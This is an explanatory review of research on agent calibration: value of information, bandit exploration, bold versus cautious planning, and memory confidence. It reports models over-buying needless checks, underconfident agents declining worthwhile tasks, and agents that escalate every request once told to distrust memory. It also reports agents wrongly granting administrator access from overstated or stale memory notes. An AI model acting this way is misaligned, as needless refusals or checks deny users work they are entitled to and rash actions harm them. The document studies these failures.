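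Information has value only if it can change what the agent does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, take this principle from Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on information value and prove a simple version of it. Suppose an agent is looking for a prize and will open box A whatever a check shows. The check may raise or lower the probability that the prize is there, but these changes average out to zero, so the expected payoff stays the same and the effort of checking is wasted. Similarly, an agent gains nothing by hedging in its notes if it then does what it was going to do anyway.

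*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models pay for information only when it is worth the price. Its simulated collaborations have known probabilities and costs, so the best choice at every step can be calculated. In 74 scenarios, the model had to decide at the start whether to pay to test one of two partners or sources. The test was not worth its price in 32 of these, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought it in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 needless tests, and 61 of these would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved the later decisions.

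In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the study's 324 scenarios, so not all current models have this fault.

In the 42 scenarios where a test was worth running, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it eight times and Qwen3.8 27B five times. But needless testing was a serious problem for Sonnet and Gemini, and weaker confidence labels would probably make it worse.

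An agent that buys many tests also doesn't necessarily learn the most. Chu and Huang matched seven scenarios in which a model could buy an audit with seven in which it could learn the same thing by giving a partner some work and watching the result. Sonnet bought the worthwhile audit every time. In the other seven, it always chose the cheapest immediate option, although the informative one would have saved more in the long run.

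### Damage that cannot be undone

So far, a wrong commitment has cost the agent only the prize. Suppose that it also does permanent damage D, measured in the same units. Committing now pays p − (1 − p)D on average, while checking in the two-box game still pays γ. The agent should commit only if

p > (γ + D) ÷ (1 + D)

or, put another way, if its chance of being wrong is below (1 − γ) ÷ (1 + D). The damage divides the risk that the agent should accept by 1 + D. The table shows the effect when checks are expensive (γ = 0.6).

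| Damage D | Commit if p is above | Most that needless checking can lose | Most that rash commitment can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 2.10 |

Without damage, needless checking has the larger worst-case loss at this checking penalty. Overconfidence has the larger one once D exceeds 0.6, so serious irreversible damage can make overconfidence the worse error even when the checking penalty is high.

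It also makes small errors at the top of the scale matter more. At D = 9, the threshold is 0.96. If Agent-BRACE's "confirmed" claims are true 95 per cent of the time, the lowest rate consistent with Singh and colleagues' results, an agent that treats them as certain will commit when it should check and lose 0.10 on average, although the label is only 5 points too strong.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness area whose future value is uncertain. Society can build later but cannot restore the wilderness after building. They showed that preserving the land therefore has extra value if people can expect to learn more in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

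For example, suppose building a dam has a 60 per cent chance of a net gain of 6 and a 40 per cent chance of a net loss of 4. The expected gain is 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, so building looks worthwhile. If the society waits until it knows which outcome would occur, it builds only when there would be a gain, and its expected gain is 3.6. Learning first is therefore worth 1.6. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that the quasi-option value is the value of learning conditional on preserving the land, and that it excludes any losses from the delay. If the society loses more than 1.6 by waiting, it should build now.

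The argument also depends on the prospect of learning more. If nobody will know more about the valley in ten years, waiting has no quasi-option value, just as a check that can't change the agent's decision has no value. Some of the results assume an all-or-nothing choice, and *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that they change if the society can develop part of the land. An agent often has a partial option too, such as editing a copy of a file and keeping the original.

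An agent may also be able to decline to act. Wang and colleagues discuss an agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago and is about to ship something there. It should ship printed documents without checking, but confirm the address before shipping a valuable item, and decline if it can't. They prove that as the loss from a mistake grows, the best choice can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without checking.

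An example with invented numbers shows how miscalibration shifts these limits. Declining costs 1. A check costs 0.1 and is right 90 per cent of the time. The address has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and shipping to a wrong address costs X, so shipping unchecked costs 0.2X on average. If the agent checks and ships only when the check confirms the address, it pays 0.1 for the check, declines 26 per cent of the time, and ships to a wrong address 2 per cent of the time, for an average total of 0.36 + 0.02X. Checking therefore costs less than shipping unchecked if X is above 2, and less than declining outright if X is below 32. The other rows repeat the calculation for agents that misjudge the 20 per cent chance.

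| Agent's estimate that the address is wrong | Ship unchecked if X is below | Check if X is between | Decline without checking if X is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (overconfident) | 5.3 | 5.3 and 152 | 152 |
| 20% (calibrated) | 2 | 2 and 32 | 32 |
| 40% (underconfident) | 1.4 | 1.4 and 12 | 12 |

As expected, the overconfident agent ships without checking when X is between 2 and 5.3. But when X is between 12 and 32, the underconfident agent gives up without checking, even though checking would be worthwhile. So if an agent can decline, too much doubt can make it stop looking earlier, contrary to the usual argument that a hedging agent keeps looking.

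### Caution in the threshold or in the belief

A designer can make an agent more cautious by raising the certainty it needs before it commits, or by having it state less certainty than it has. For a single kind of decision, the two can be equivalent. Suppose a policy commits whenever a label stands for a probability above 0.75, in a game where γ is 0.95, and so commits too readily. Lowering every label by 20 points produces the same actions as raising the threshold to 0.95, so underconfident labels fully correct the policy.

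The correction fails when the penalty for checking changes. If γ falls to 0.75, the original threshold is right, but the agent with lowered labels still checks whenever p is below 0.95. At p = 0.94, it loses 0.19. If the labels are calibrated and the caution is in the threshold, the designer can adjust the threshold without changing the beliefs, and can use the same list of beliefs for decisions with very different stakes. Designers can also build planners that share one map and differ only in caution.

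Wang and colleagues built an agent on this principle. It estimates how likely each memory is to be wrong, and accounts for the stakes only in the loss attached to the action. They tested 500 cases at each of three levels of loss, keeping the memories and the action the same. The agent checked in 0, 15.8 and 62.8 per cent of cases as the loss rose. At the highest level it took no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the loss took them in 64.2 per cent of cases. Both versions completed the same share of tasks safely. At the middle level, however, the two behaved identically, taking harmful actions in 64.2 per cent of cases, so how well the method works depends on the losses and limits its designers set.

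A careful threshold does not help if the confidence values are badly wrong. When Wang and colleagues applied a decision rule to raw confidence values, it never triggered a check, and 65.8 per cent of cases ended in a harmful action. When they applied the same rule to calibrated values, no case ended in a harmful action, and every safe action was still carried out.

Hedging can also make an agent less cautious when the claim is a warning. If an agent is 90 per cent sure that a file is the only copy but reports 60 per cent, it or another agent reading its notes will be more willing to delete the file. Hedging protects against rash action only when the claim is a reason to act.

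But designers cannot always adjust the threshold. They may not be able to retrain the model that makes the decisions, or they may not know how much harm its mistakes will do. Biologists and psychologists have debated a similar question about people. Error management theory holds that evolution favours biases that avoid the more harmful of two errors. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish cautious behaviour from biased belief. They argue that the theory's claim about beliefs depends on the mind having only a limited capacity for accurate ones, which can make biased beliefs useful. Without that limit, people can behave cautiously while holding accurate beliefs.

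The designer of an agent whose policy has a fixed threshold faces a similar constraint. If the threshold is too low and the stakes are similar across decisions, weaker confidence labels may be the best correction available. They will work only if the policy responds to them, which was doubtful for several of the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

Their experiments also suggest a better remedy, which is to enforce a stopping rule in the program that runs the model. When the program allowed the model only to answer after five useless results in a row, every model did better on questions where the search tool had failed. Putting a stopping rule in the prompt worked only partly at best. Telling the models that each search carried a penalty of 0.05, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, did not make the three smallest ones stop when the evidence ran out; they still waited for the last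 action. A developer who can't change the model's policy can therefore sometimes set the threshold in the program instead. The threshold has to suit the environment, because a limit of five would stop the model from using a tool that recovers after six failures.

### Giving a model the probabilities

Ding and colleagues tested whether a model can find the right balance once it has good probabilities. They had Qwen3-8B play 100 games of Pandora's box with three boxes and various values of γ. When the prompt included the probabilities, the model played optimally in 94 per cent of the games and earned 0.625 on average, close to the 0.649 of perfect play. When the prompt left them out, it played optimally in 23 per cent and earned 0.476. Without the probabilities, a model can match the best strategy only by luck, so this comparison shows that the model can use accurate beliefs but provides little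 evidence about the harm from miscalibrated ones.

The model also needed to reason before acting. With reasoning switched off, it played optimally in only 20 per cent of the games, even when it had the probabilities. In one of these games, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. The model checked the least likely box, then the most likely one, and then committed to the remaining one for a reward of 0.04. Committing to the most likely box at once would have earned 0.68 on average. With reasoning switched on, the model compared 0.68 with the expected reward of 0.192 from checking first, and committed.

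In a second test, the model answered questions about obscure facts and could retrieve a document before answering. Retrieval reduced the reward, multiplying it by a factor γ between 0.1 and 0.65.

| Method | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
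| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and calibrated confidence | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

The model that retrieved almost every time was the most accurate, but it earned a lower reward than the selective models. This ranking depends on how much retrieval reduces the reward. At γ = 0.95, near-constant retrieval would earn at least 0.619 × 0.95 = 0.588. The selective models could earn no more than their accuracy, about 0.51, unless they changed their behaviour.

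The calibrated confidence came from isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with the truth rate observed at that level while keeping the values in order. It cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The original error must have been mostly overconfidence, because the model answered only about 23 per cent of the questions correctly without help, too few for underconfidence to explain much of the error. But supplying the corrected values raised the reward by only 0.010, less than the 0.039 already gained from reasoning.

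In the third experiment, the agent had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could test parts of the format first or run its code and see whether it worked. The researchers varied the discount that running code applied to the reward, from the square root of a test's discount to its fourth power. One run therefore reduced the reward as much as half a test at one extreme and four tests at the other. After reinforcement learning on this reward, the agent still ran a test before its first attempt at the code every time, whatever the discounts were.

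Ding and colleagues then trained an agent that also received format probabilities, which a small separate model estimated from the file's name. This agent sometimes ran its code first, and did so less often as the penalty for running code increased. Its average reward was 0.268, against 0.259 for the agent without probabilities. The advantage was statistically significant when the penalty for running code was half the penalty for a test or equal to it, and disappeared when it was two or four times as large. This fits the two-box calculation, because always testing first loses little reward when the penalty for a test is relatively small.

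The same experiment comes close to comparing hedging with overconfidence. The agent earned 0.269 with the learned probabilities, 0.251 when the researchers gave every option equal probability, and 0.203 when they swapped the probabilities of the right and wrong options and set the wrong one to 95 per cent. Ding and colleagues conclude that being confidently wrong is much more harmful than being uncertain. But the swapped probabilities also misled the agent about which option was most likely. A fairer test of overconfidence would keep the learned ranking of the options and only push the top probability towards 1.

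Even exact probabilities do not guarantee good decisions. Chu and Huang gave them to models in 24 scenarios about contracts, disclosure and similar problems. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones, so each gained only one correct decision.

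## Cautious and bold planners in unmapped environments

In Pandora's box, the agent knows what boxes there are and only has to decide whether to check one first. An agent in an unmapped building also has to find a route through rooms it has not seen. It can plan as far as it has seen and then look again, or it can guess the rest of the map and set off for the goal. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares these two strategies.

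A cautious agent ("conservative" in the paper) relies only on the problem description and its own observations. These are rarely enough to plan as far as the goal, so it plans towards a subgoal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends the plan when it gets there. A bold agent ("aggressive") guesses every missing fact and plans all the way to the goal. It replans only when the environment rejects an action.

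### The agents and the environments

Each strategy came in two versions. In the direct version, the language model wrote the list of actions itself. In the solver version, it described the environment in a formal language called PDDL, and a conventional planning program, the solver, worked out the actions. In PDDL, a domain file defines what each action does, and a problem file lists the objects, the current state and the goal. The solver treats anything missing from the problem file as false, so it can't plan a route through a door that isn't listed there. The cautious strategy therefore needs a subgoal that the solver can reach using only known facts. Huang and colleagues took this method from *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

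The first environment, Coin Collector, has floor plans with nine rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. The rooms are identified only by number, so common sense doesn't help the agent guess the connections. In some runs, the researchers therefore gave the bold agents ten statistics, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of the floor plans. Five were about connections present in 81 to 86 per cent of the plans, and the other five were about connections present in 8 to 19 per cent.

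The second environment is a simplified ALFWorld. The agent has to carry an object to a place in another room of a five-room home, without being told where anything is or how the rooms connect. It gets no statistics here, but a model can guess that a teapot is more likely to be in the dining room than in the bedroom.

Each environment had 100 problems. The researchers tested DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, although Gemini attempted only ten of the ALFWorld problems. They counted solved problems, failed attempts and model calls. An attempt usually fails because the environment rejects an action. A bold agent that writes its actions directly makes one call per attempt, while a cautious one may make several because it extends its plan after each success.

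### Failed attempts against model calls

These are the results for Coin Collector, averaged over the three models:

| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, direct | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Bold, direct | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Bold, direct, with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Cautious, solver | 92% | 0.73 | 5.14 |
| Bold, solver | 91% | 2.96 | 4.19 |
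| Bold, solver, with statistics | 90% | 2.08 | 3.27 |

The two strategies solved about the same share of problems. The solver versions did worse mainly because Qwen often wrote PDDL that the solver could not use, with either strategy. But the attempt limit was generous, at one more than the number of hidden connections (9 to 12 attempts), which is the most a logical agent should need. A tighter limit might have hurt the bold agents, which used more attempts.

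With the statistics, the bold agents made 42 per cent fewer calls than the cautious ones in the direct version and 36 per cent fewer in the solver version. Without the statistics, the differences were only 13 and 19 per cent.

As with the checks in Pandora's box, the better strategy depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the statistics, a bold direct agent made 1.84 fewer calls per problem than a cautious one but failed 1.49 more times, so boldness is better if each failure does less harm than about 1.2 extra calls. That harm excludes the call for a new plan, which is already in the total. Without the statistics, the bold agent made only 0.58 fewer calls and failed 2.76 more times, which lowers the threshold to about 0.2 calls.

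Both sides of this trade-off increased on longer routes. When the coin was two moves away, the cautious direct agents made 3.14 calls, and the bold ones without statistics failed 1.93 times. When it was five or six moves away, the same cautious agents made 6.62 calls, and the same bold ones failed 4.24 times.

Boldness accounts for only part of the 42 per cent saving, because the cautious agents did not receive the statistics. The statistics alone reduced the bold direct agents' calls from 3.79 to 2.53, about two-thirds of the total saving. A cautious agent could have used them to choose which door to try first without assuming anything about what lay behind it. Huang and colleagues count this as a form of commitment and did not test it.

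The comparison also leaves out the number of moves, which matters in games that limit them. The researchers report moves only for some simple search programs without a language model. The shortest route averaged 4.09 actions. A program that always walked to the nearest unvisited room averaged 7.15, and one that filled in the missing connections by a fixed rule and headed for the coin averaged 13.60. A model with good statistics would presumably guess better than this rule, but wrong guesses can use up moves as well as calls.

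Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, found a similar saving in question answering with search and database tools. Agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only after a tool call failed were about as accurate as agents that planned one call at a time, and they typically read a third to a half as much text. The step-by-step agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same call. On one set of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash did this in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent when it wrote complete plans. This is not quite a test of caution, because a step-by-step agent can still guess. Failed lookups also do no damage in these tasks. Otani and colleagues note that planning step by step may still be better in exploratory or highly uncertain environments.

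### Errors that caution does not prevent

On ALFWorld, the direct agents followed the same pattern, but the solver-based agents did not:

| Agent | Model | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, direct | DeepSeek | 100% | 1.33 | 5.69 |
| Bold, direct | DeepSeek | 98% | 2.83 | 3.81 |
| Cautious, solver | DeepSeek | 63% | 11.58 | 24.41 |
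| Bold, solver | DeepSeek | 75% | 10.65 | 12.34 |
| Cautious, direct | Qwen | 100% | 0.14 | 5.89 |
| Bold, direct | Qwen | 100% | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Cautious, solver | Qwen | 30% | 5.29 | 18.26 |
| Bold, solver | Qwen | 26% | 3.07 | 6.20 |

With a solver, the cautious agents made two to three times as many calls as the bold ones. They also failed more often, except on Gemini's ten problems, where the cautious agent failed slightly less often (5.7 times against 6.1) but made 18.6 calls against 7.5.

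Qwen's low failure counts are misleading. Its bold solver-based agent left 74 problems unsolved but averaged only 3.33 attempts out of a possible 20, so most of the unsuccessful runs must have ended early, with fewer chances to fail.

Huang and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld is hard to describe in PDDL. They did not sort these failures by cause, but they did sort those in Coin Collector, where DeepSeek's cautious solver-based agent failed 1.59 times per problem. Of those failures, 1.52 came from a problem file that put the agent in the wrong room, usually because the model had copied in the starting room after the agent had left it. None came from a guess about an unseen connection.

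Caution therefore prevented mistakes about what the agent had not seen, but not about what it already knew. A cautious agent may even have more chances to make the second kind of mistake, because it updates its file more often.

### Probabilities written down as facts

Huang and colleagues also counted how many of the unobserved connections in the bold agents' problem files came from the statistics. The models used the high-percentage statistics much more than the low-percentage ones, and the researchers conclude that models treat such probabilities nearly as facts.

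This is partly because ordinary PDDL has no way to express that a connection is 84 per cent likely, so the model must either include it or leave it out. Including it is a sensible guess for an agent instructed to plan all the way to the goal. The study also had no statistics between 20 and 80 per cent, so it can't show whether a model would write down a 60 per cent chance as a fact. But the five high statistics, at 81 to 86 per cent, all fall within Kent's range for "probable".

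Gemini's behaviour is stronger evidence. It sometimes put a likely connection back into the file after observing that the connection was absent. When it had the statistics, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem, while the other two models showed no such increase. Gemini's error is close to what *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls premature commitment, in which an agent settles on something early and so misses a useful revision.

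Once a probable connection is recorded in the file as a fact, the solver can't take the risk into account. If a route depends on three independent connections that are each 83 per cent likely to exist, the route has only a 57 per cent chance of existing. The solver would still choose it over a slightly longer route that the agent has already walked.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that information about uncertainty is lost whenever one part of a system passes a finished decision to another. A plan, a search query or a field in a form records what the first part chose, but not whether the choice was nearly a tie. Every model they tested was less overconfident about an earlier result when it also received a signal of how uncertain that result was.

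A weak confidence label offers no protection if a later step treats the claim as fact. Underconfidence also makes no difference to a bold agent that always picks the most likely option. If its labels rate a connection that is 86 per cent likely at 66 per cent, and lower the alternatives too, the agent still includes that connection in its plan.

Hedges can also disappear from ordinary prose, which can remove the protection they give. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested agents that decide whether to grant someone access based on a stored note about her role. The note said that Alice was an administrator, though she was only allowed to view files. When the note stated this flatly, all five models wrongly granted 81 per cent of the requests. When it said that she was "probably" an administrator, two models granted none and the other three granted 24 to 40 per cent.

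Two commercial memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote a hedged remark as a statement of fact in all ten trials, while a store that kept the original wording never did. This can cause harm even without an attacker. In one test, Alice had lost her role as an administrator, but the change was never recorded in the memory tool. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

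A separate "unverified" tag was less reliable than a hedge in the claim itself. In a similar test, the tag reduced wrong grants from 77 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen-2.5-72B. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but every model then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. The three models that could also check an official directory made the right decision every time. These tests are small and artificial, but they suggest that developers should keep the confidence word inside the claim and give the agent something to check it against.

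### Mixing the two strategies

Huang and colleagues also tried two hybrids on Coin Collector. The fixed hybrid starts boldly and becomes cautious after a set number of failures. The free hybrid lets the model choose between relying on what it knows and guessing. These are the averages for direct agents, with the statistics available to all but the cautious one:

| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
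|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Free hybrid | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| Fixed hybrid | 1.05 | 2.87 |
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.37 |

The fixed hybrid avoids about half a failure per problem compared with the bold agent, and uses a third of a call more. Full caution avoids one more failure than the fixed hybrid, with 1.5 more calls. The fixed hybrid is therefore the best of the three if a failure does as much harm as 0.7 to 1.5 calls. Above that range, full caution is better.

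The hybrids were less dependable with a solver. DeepSeek's fixed hybrid failed 2.24 times per problem with the statistics, more than either the bold agent (2.03) or the cautious one (1.59), mainly because it also lost track of the agent's location.

The free hybrid is the study's closest test of letting a model act on its own confidence. With the statistics, all three models acted almost as boldly as the bold agents. Without the statistics, DeepSeek's failures fell from 3.10 to 1.08 per problem and Qwen's from 2.61 to 1.18, so these two apparently guessed less when they had less information. Gemini's fell only from 2.69 to 2.16.

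For the other agents, caution came from the prompt. Cautious agents were instructed not to assume any information, and bold ones to infer whatever was missing. The researchers did not measure how sure the models were, so a cautious agent was not necessarily underconfident. It might have thought a connection very likely but not used it because of the instruction. The experiment varied how much certainty an agent needed before acting, not how much it claimed to have, so it does not directly compare underconfident labels with overconfident ones.

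### When a wrong step cannot be undone

A rejected action leaves these environments unchanged, and the agent can plan again. The study therefore measures how often bold agents make mistakes, but not how much damage a mistake could do.

The environment did not reject every wrong guess immediately. In 809 of 3,953 planning rounds on Coin Collector, a bold agent walked through a real door into a different room than it had planned. In all but four of these rounds, the environment rejected a later action in the same plan, which showed the agent that something was wrong. In a riskier environment, the steps between the wrong guess and the rejection could do harm.

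*Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011) proves that bold planning always succeeds on a certain class of problems if the agent can get from any state it might reach to any other. Each plan either reaches the goal or reveals a hidden fact. The number of hidden facts is limited, and in these problems a known fact stays known, so the agent can guess wrong only a limited number of times before it reaches the goal. This helps explain why the bold agents on Coin Collector solved as many problems as the cautious ones. Bonet and Geffner warn that optimism is not always good when the agent can't return to an earlier state.

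*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the program that won a 2004 competition for planning with uncertain outcomes. The program ignored the probabilities, treated the most likely result of each action as certain, and planned again if something else happened. In the 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, it could recover from any failure, and it reached the goal in all 30 trials on 12 of them.

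Two of the other problems involved driving with a small chance of a flat tyre. In one, the driver could call for a spare at a penalty, and the program succeeded in all 30 trials. In the other, a flat tyre without a spare ended the journey, and only one of the two routes had spares. The program succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, while another planner succeeded in all 30.

This supports the advice of Huang and colleagues to use caution for tasks such as running a laboratory protocol, and boldness where a wrong click is easy to undo. But caution is not always better when dead ends are possible. Yoon and colleagues ran a later version of the program on the 2006 competition problems, and it had the highest success rate on three of the five kinds of problem that contained dead ends. This was partly because the other planners did poorly on large problems, and partly because some of the dead ends were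 easier to avoid than in 2004.

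## Repeated choices: what happens when beliefs are too narrow or too wide

The bold planners usually discovered a wrong guess when the environment rejected a later action. An agent that repeatedly chooses between uncertain options gets no such signal. If it settles on the worse option, it still succeeds some of the time, and it learns nothing more about the option it has stopped using. A single needless check causes a limited loss, but in repeated choices both overconfidence and underconfidence can keep causing losses for as long as the agent keeps choosing.

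### Fifty delegations to two peers

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a language model delegate 50 simple arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent, but the model did not know this. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had asked each peer and how many of that peer's answers were right. It also included a warning that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5, none of which is a current frontier model, with 30 runs per setting.

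In most runs, the models chose peer A either almost every time or almost never. For comparison, the researchers ran an upper-confidence-bound rule called UCB1, which tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest score:

score = success rate so far + √(ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the round and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. The second term is a bonus for options it has rarely tried. Under this rule, the runs clustered around frequent use of peer A and some continued use of peer B.

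The models' choices were similarly polarized when the researchers varied peer A's success rate from 10 to 90 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, Qwen often gave peer A nearly all the questions. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

In a further test, where the two peers had success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, Choi and colleagues counted Qwen as locked in if it chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50 per cent of runs, the rate expected if Qwen had picked a peer at random at the start and never switched. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced the rate to 23.3 per cent. When a calculator supplied the scores and Qwen only had to choose, the rate was zero.

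The researchers also compared giving the model evidence in words and in numbers. Ten agents, each with a different document, had to decide which peers to consult about a question. Their answers scored 0.281 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when they read numerical statistics about their peers, and 0.277 when they read verbal descriptions. When an algorithm with an exploration bonus chose the peers, the score was 0.394.

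The models explored too little in these experiments, but that does not prove they were overconfident. The delegation prompt required only a choice, so it did not measure how sure the model was. A model could have had low confidence in its estimate of peer A's success rate and still picked the peer with the higher observed rate every time.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between intention and action when five frontier models chose batches of experiments, for example to find a better catalyst. The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, but they mostly chose candidates close to ones they had already tested. The strength of their intention to explore was unrelated to the novelty of their choices. Removing the earlier results from the prompt restored exploration, so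 the researchers attribute the lack of it to the models' tendency to stick to what is in the prompt.

The same study found that the models' beliefs moved too far in response to new data. That could make an agent too sure after one or two results, so overconfidence may still contribute to lock-in.

### How an unlucky start becomes permanent

Suppose an agent tries two options once each. One succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent chance that the better one fails and the worse one succeeds. If that happens and the agent always picks the option with the higher success rate so far, it never returns to the better one, because that option's rate stays at 0 and the worse one's stays above 0 after its first success. The agent then gets 0.1 fewer successes per round, on average, than if it had picked the better option.

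Choi and colleagues use this argument to prove that such an agent can keep losing for ever. In their example, one peer succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The unlucky start has probability 1/16, and the agent then loses 0.5 a round, so its average loss is at least 1/32 a round however long it plays.

An agent that splits its choices evenly never gets stuck in this way. But with success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, it loses 0.05 a round in every run, and on average this is worse than following the raw success rates. The agent that follows them settles on the worse option in 29 to 44 per cent of runs (if it breaks ties at random):

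- In 20 per cent of runs, it has the unlucky start described above.
- In another 20 per cent, both options fail at first. The agent then stays with whichever succeeds first, which is the worse one 45 per cent of the time.
- In 30 per cent, both succeed at first, and the agent ends up with the worse one at most half the time.
- In the remaining 30 per cent, only the better one succeeds, and the agent stays with it.

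Its average long-run loss is therefore between 0.029 and 0.044 a round. Permanent hedging avoids the worst runs but makes the average run worse.

Hedging helps only if it shrinks as the evidence grows. The UCB rule does this by adding a bonus to each option's success rate, which gets smaller as the agent tries that option more. Suppose the better option failed on its only try, and the worse one has succeeded on two of four tries. In round six, the better option scores 0 + √1.79 = 1.34 and the worse one 0.5 + √(1.79 ÷ 4) = 1.17, so the agent goes back to the better option. As it keeps trying both, the bonuses shrink and it chooses the better one more often.

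### Thompson sampling with the wrong width

In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, how much an agent explores depends on how confident it is. The agent keeps a probability distribution, called the posterior, for each option's average reward. In each round it draws one random value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. When the distributions are wide, the agent sometimes picks a rarely tried option, but when they are narrow, it nearly always picks the one with the best record.

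Researchers judge these methods by their regret, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T (linear regret), the average loss per round stays about the same. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round falls towards zero.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, simulated agents choosing between two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. Each agent began with misleading beliefs, expecting 0.1 from the better option and 0.9 from the worse. The researchers made one agent's beliefs too wide by multiplying the posterior variance by about 20, and another's too narrow by multiplying it by 0.09. Over 100 rounds, both lost more reward than an agent with the correct posterior. The agent with narrow beliefs mostly chose the worse option.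 The agent with wide beliefs also chose that option too often, but collected enough evidence to learn which was better. Adding some random choices helped the agent with narrow beliefs but not the one with wide beliefs.

Phan and colleagues also prove that a small error in the posterior can cause linear regret in either direction. They measure the error by α-divergence, a family of measures in which the number α determines which kinds of error count most. Their three main theorems are:

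- If α is above 0, and the agent's initial beliefs give the worse of two options some chance of being better, an approximation with an arbitrarily small error can choose the worse option with a constant probability in every round. Regret is then linear because of too much exploration.
- If α is below 1, an approximation can choose the worse option every time. This requires that the agent's initial beliefs about that option's reward be independent of its beliefs about the gap between the two, so that trying it reveals nothing about the gap. How small the error can be depends on how much the initial beliefs favour the worse option.
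- If α is 0 or below, occasional random choices make regret grow more slowly than T, even when the error is large. Their probability must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with 1/t. The theorem also requires certain standard reward distributions.

The first theorem shows that some posteriors that are too wide cause linear regret, but not that all of them do. Its proof moves a fixed share of the better option's probability to the worse one, however much evidence the agent has. This is closer to splitting choices evenly forever than to ordinary underconfidence. A posterior with four times the correct variance still narrows as evidence comes in.

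Posteriors that are too narrow are more dangerous than ones that are too wide. *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (Saha and Kveton, 2023) notes that overestimating how much rewards vary increases regret, while underestimating it may lead to linear regret, because the agent commits early to a worse option. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves a similar result for KL-UCB, another upper-confidence rule. If the best option's rewards vary more than the rule assumes, expected regret can grow as a power of T, with an exponent arbitrarily close to 1, depending on how far off the assumption is. Rewards that come in streaks have a similar effect, because the agent treats them as more independent evidence than they are.

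Fan and Glynn also show that large losses can occur even when the assumptions are right. For algorithms that achieve the lowest possible expected regret, including Thompson sampling, the chance of a regret above x is roughly 1/x. The most likely cause is that the best option does badly on its first few tries. An upper-confidence rule modified to explore 1 + b times as much reduces the chance to roughly 1/x¹⁺ᵇ. With twice as much exploration, the chance of a regret above 1,000 would fall from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. These figures are only orders of magnitude for long runs.

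How much deliberate widening costs is the subject of Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*. They multiply the variance of each draw by σ and prove that the agent tries an option that is worse by Δ about

2σ × ln(T ÷ σ) ÷ Δ²

times. The theorem assumes a fixed number of options and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. It also requires σ to grow with T, though this growth can be extremely slow and must not be too fast. Regret is then still roughly logarithmic in T, but multiplied by σ.

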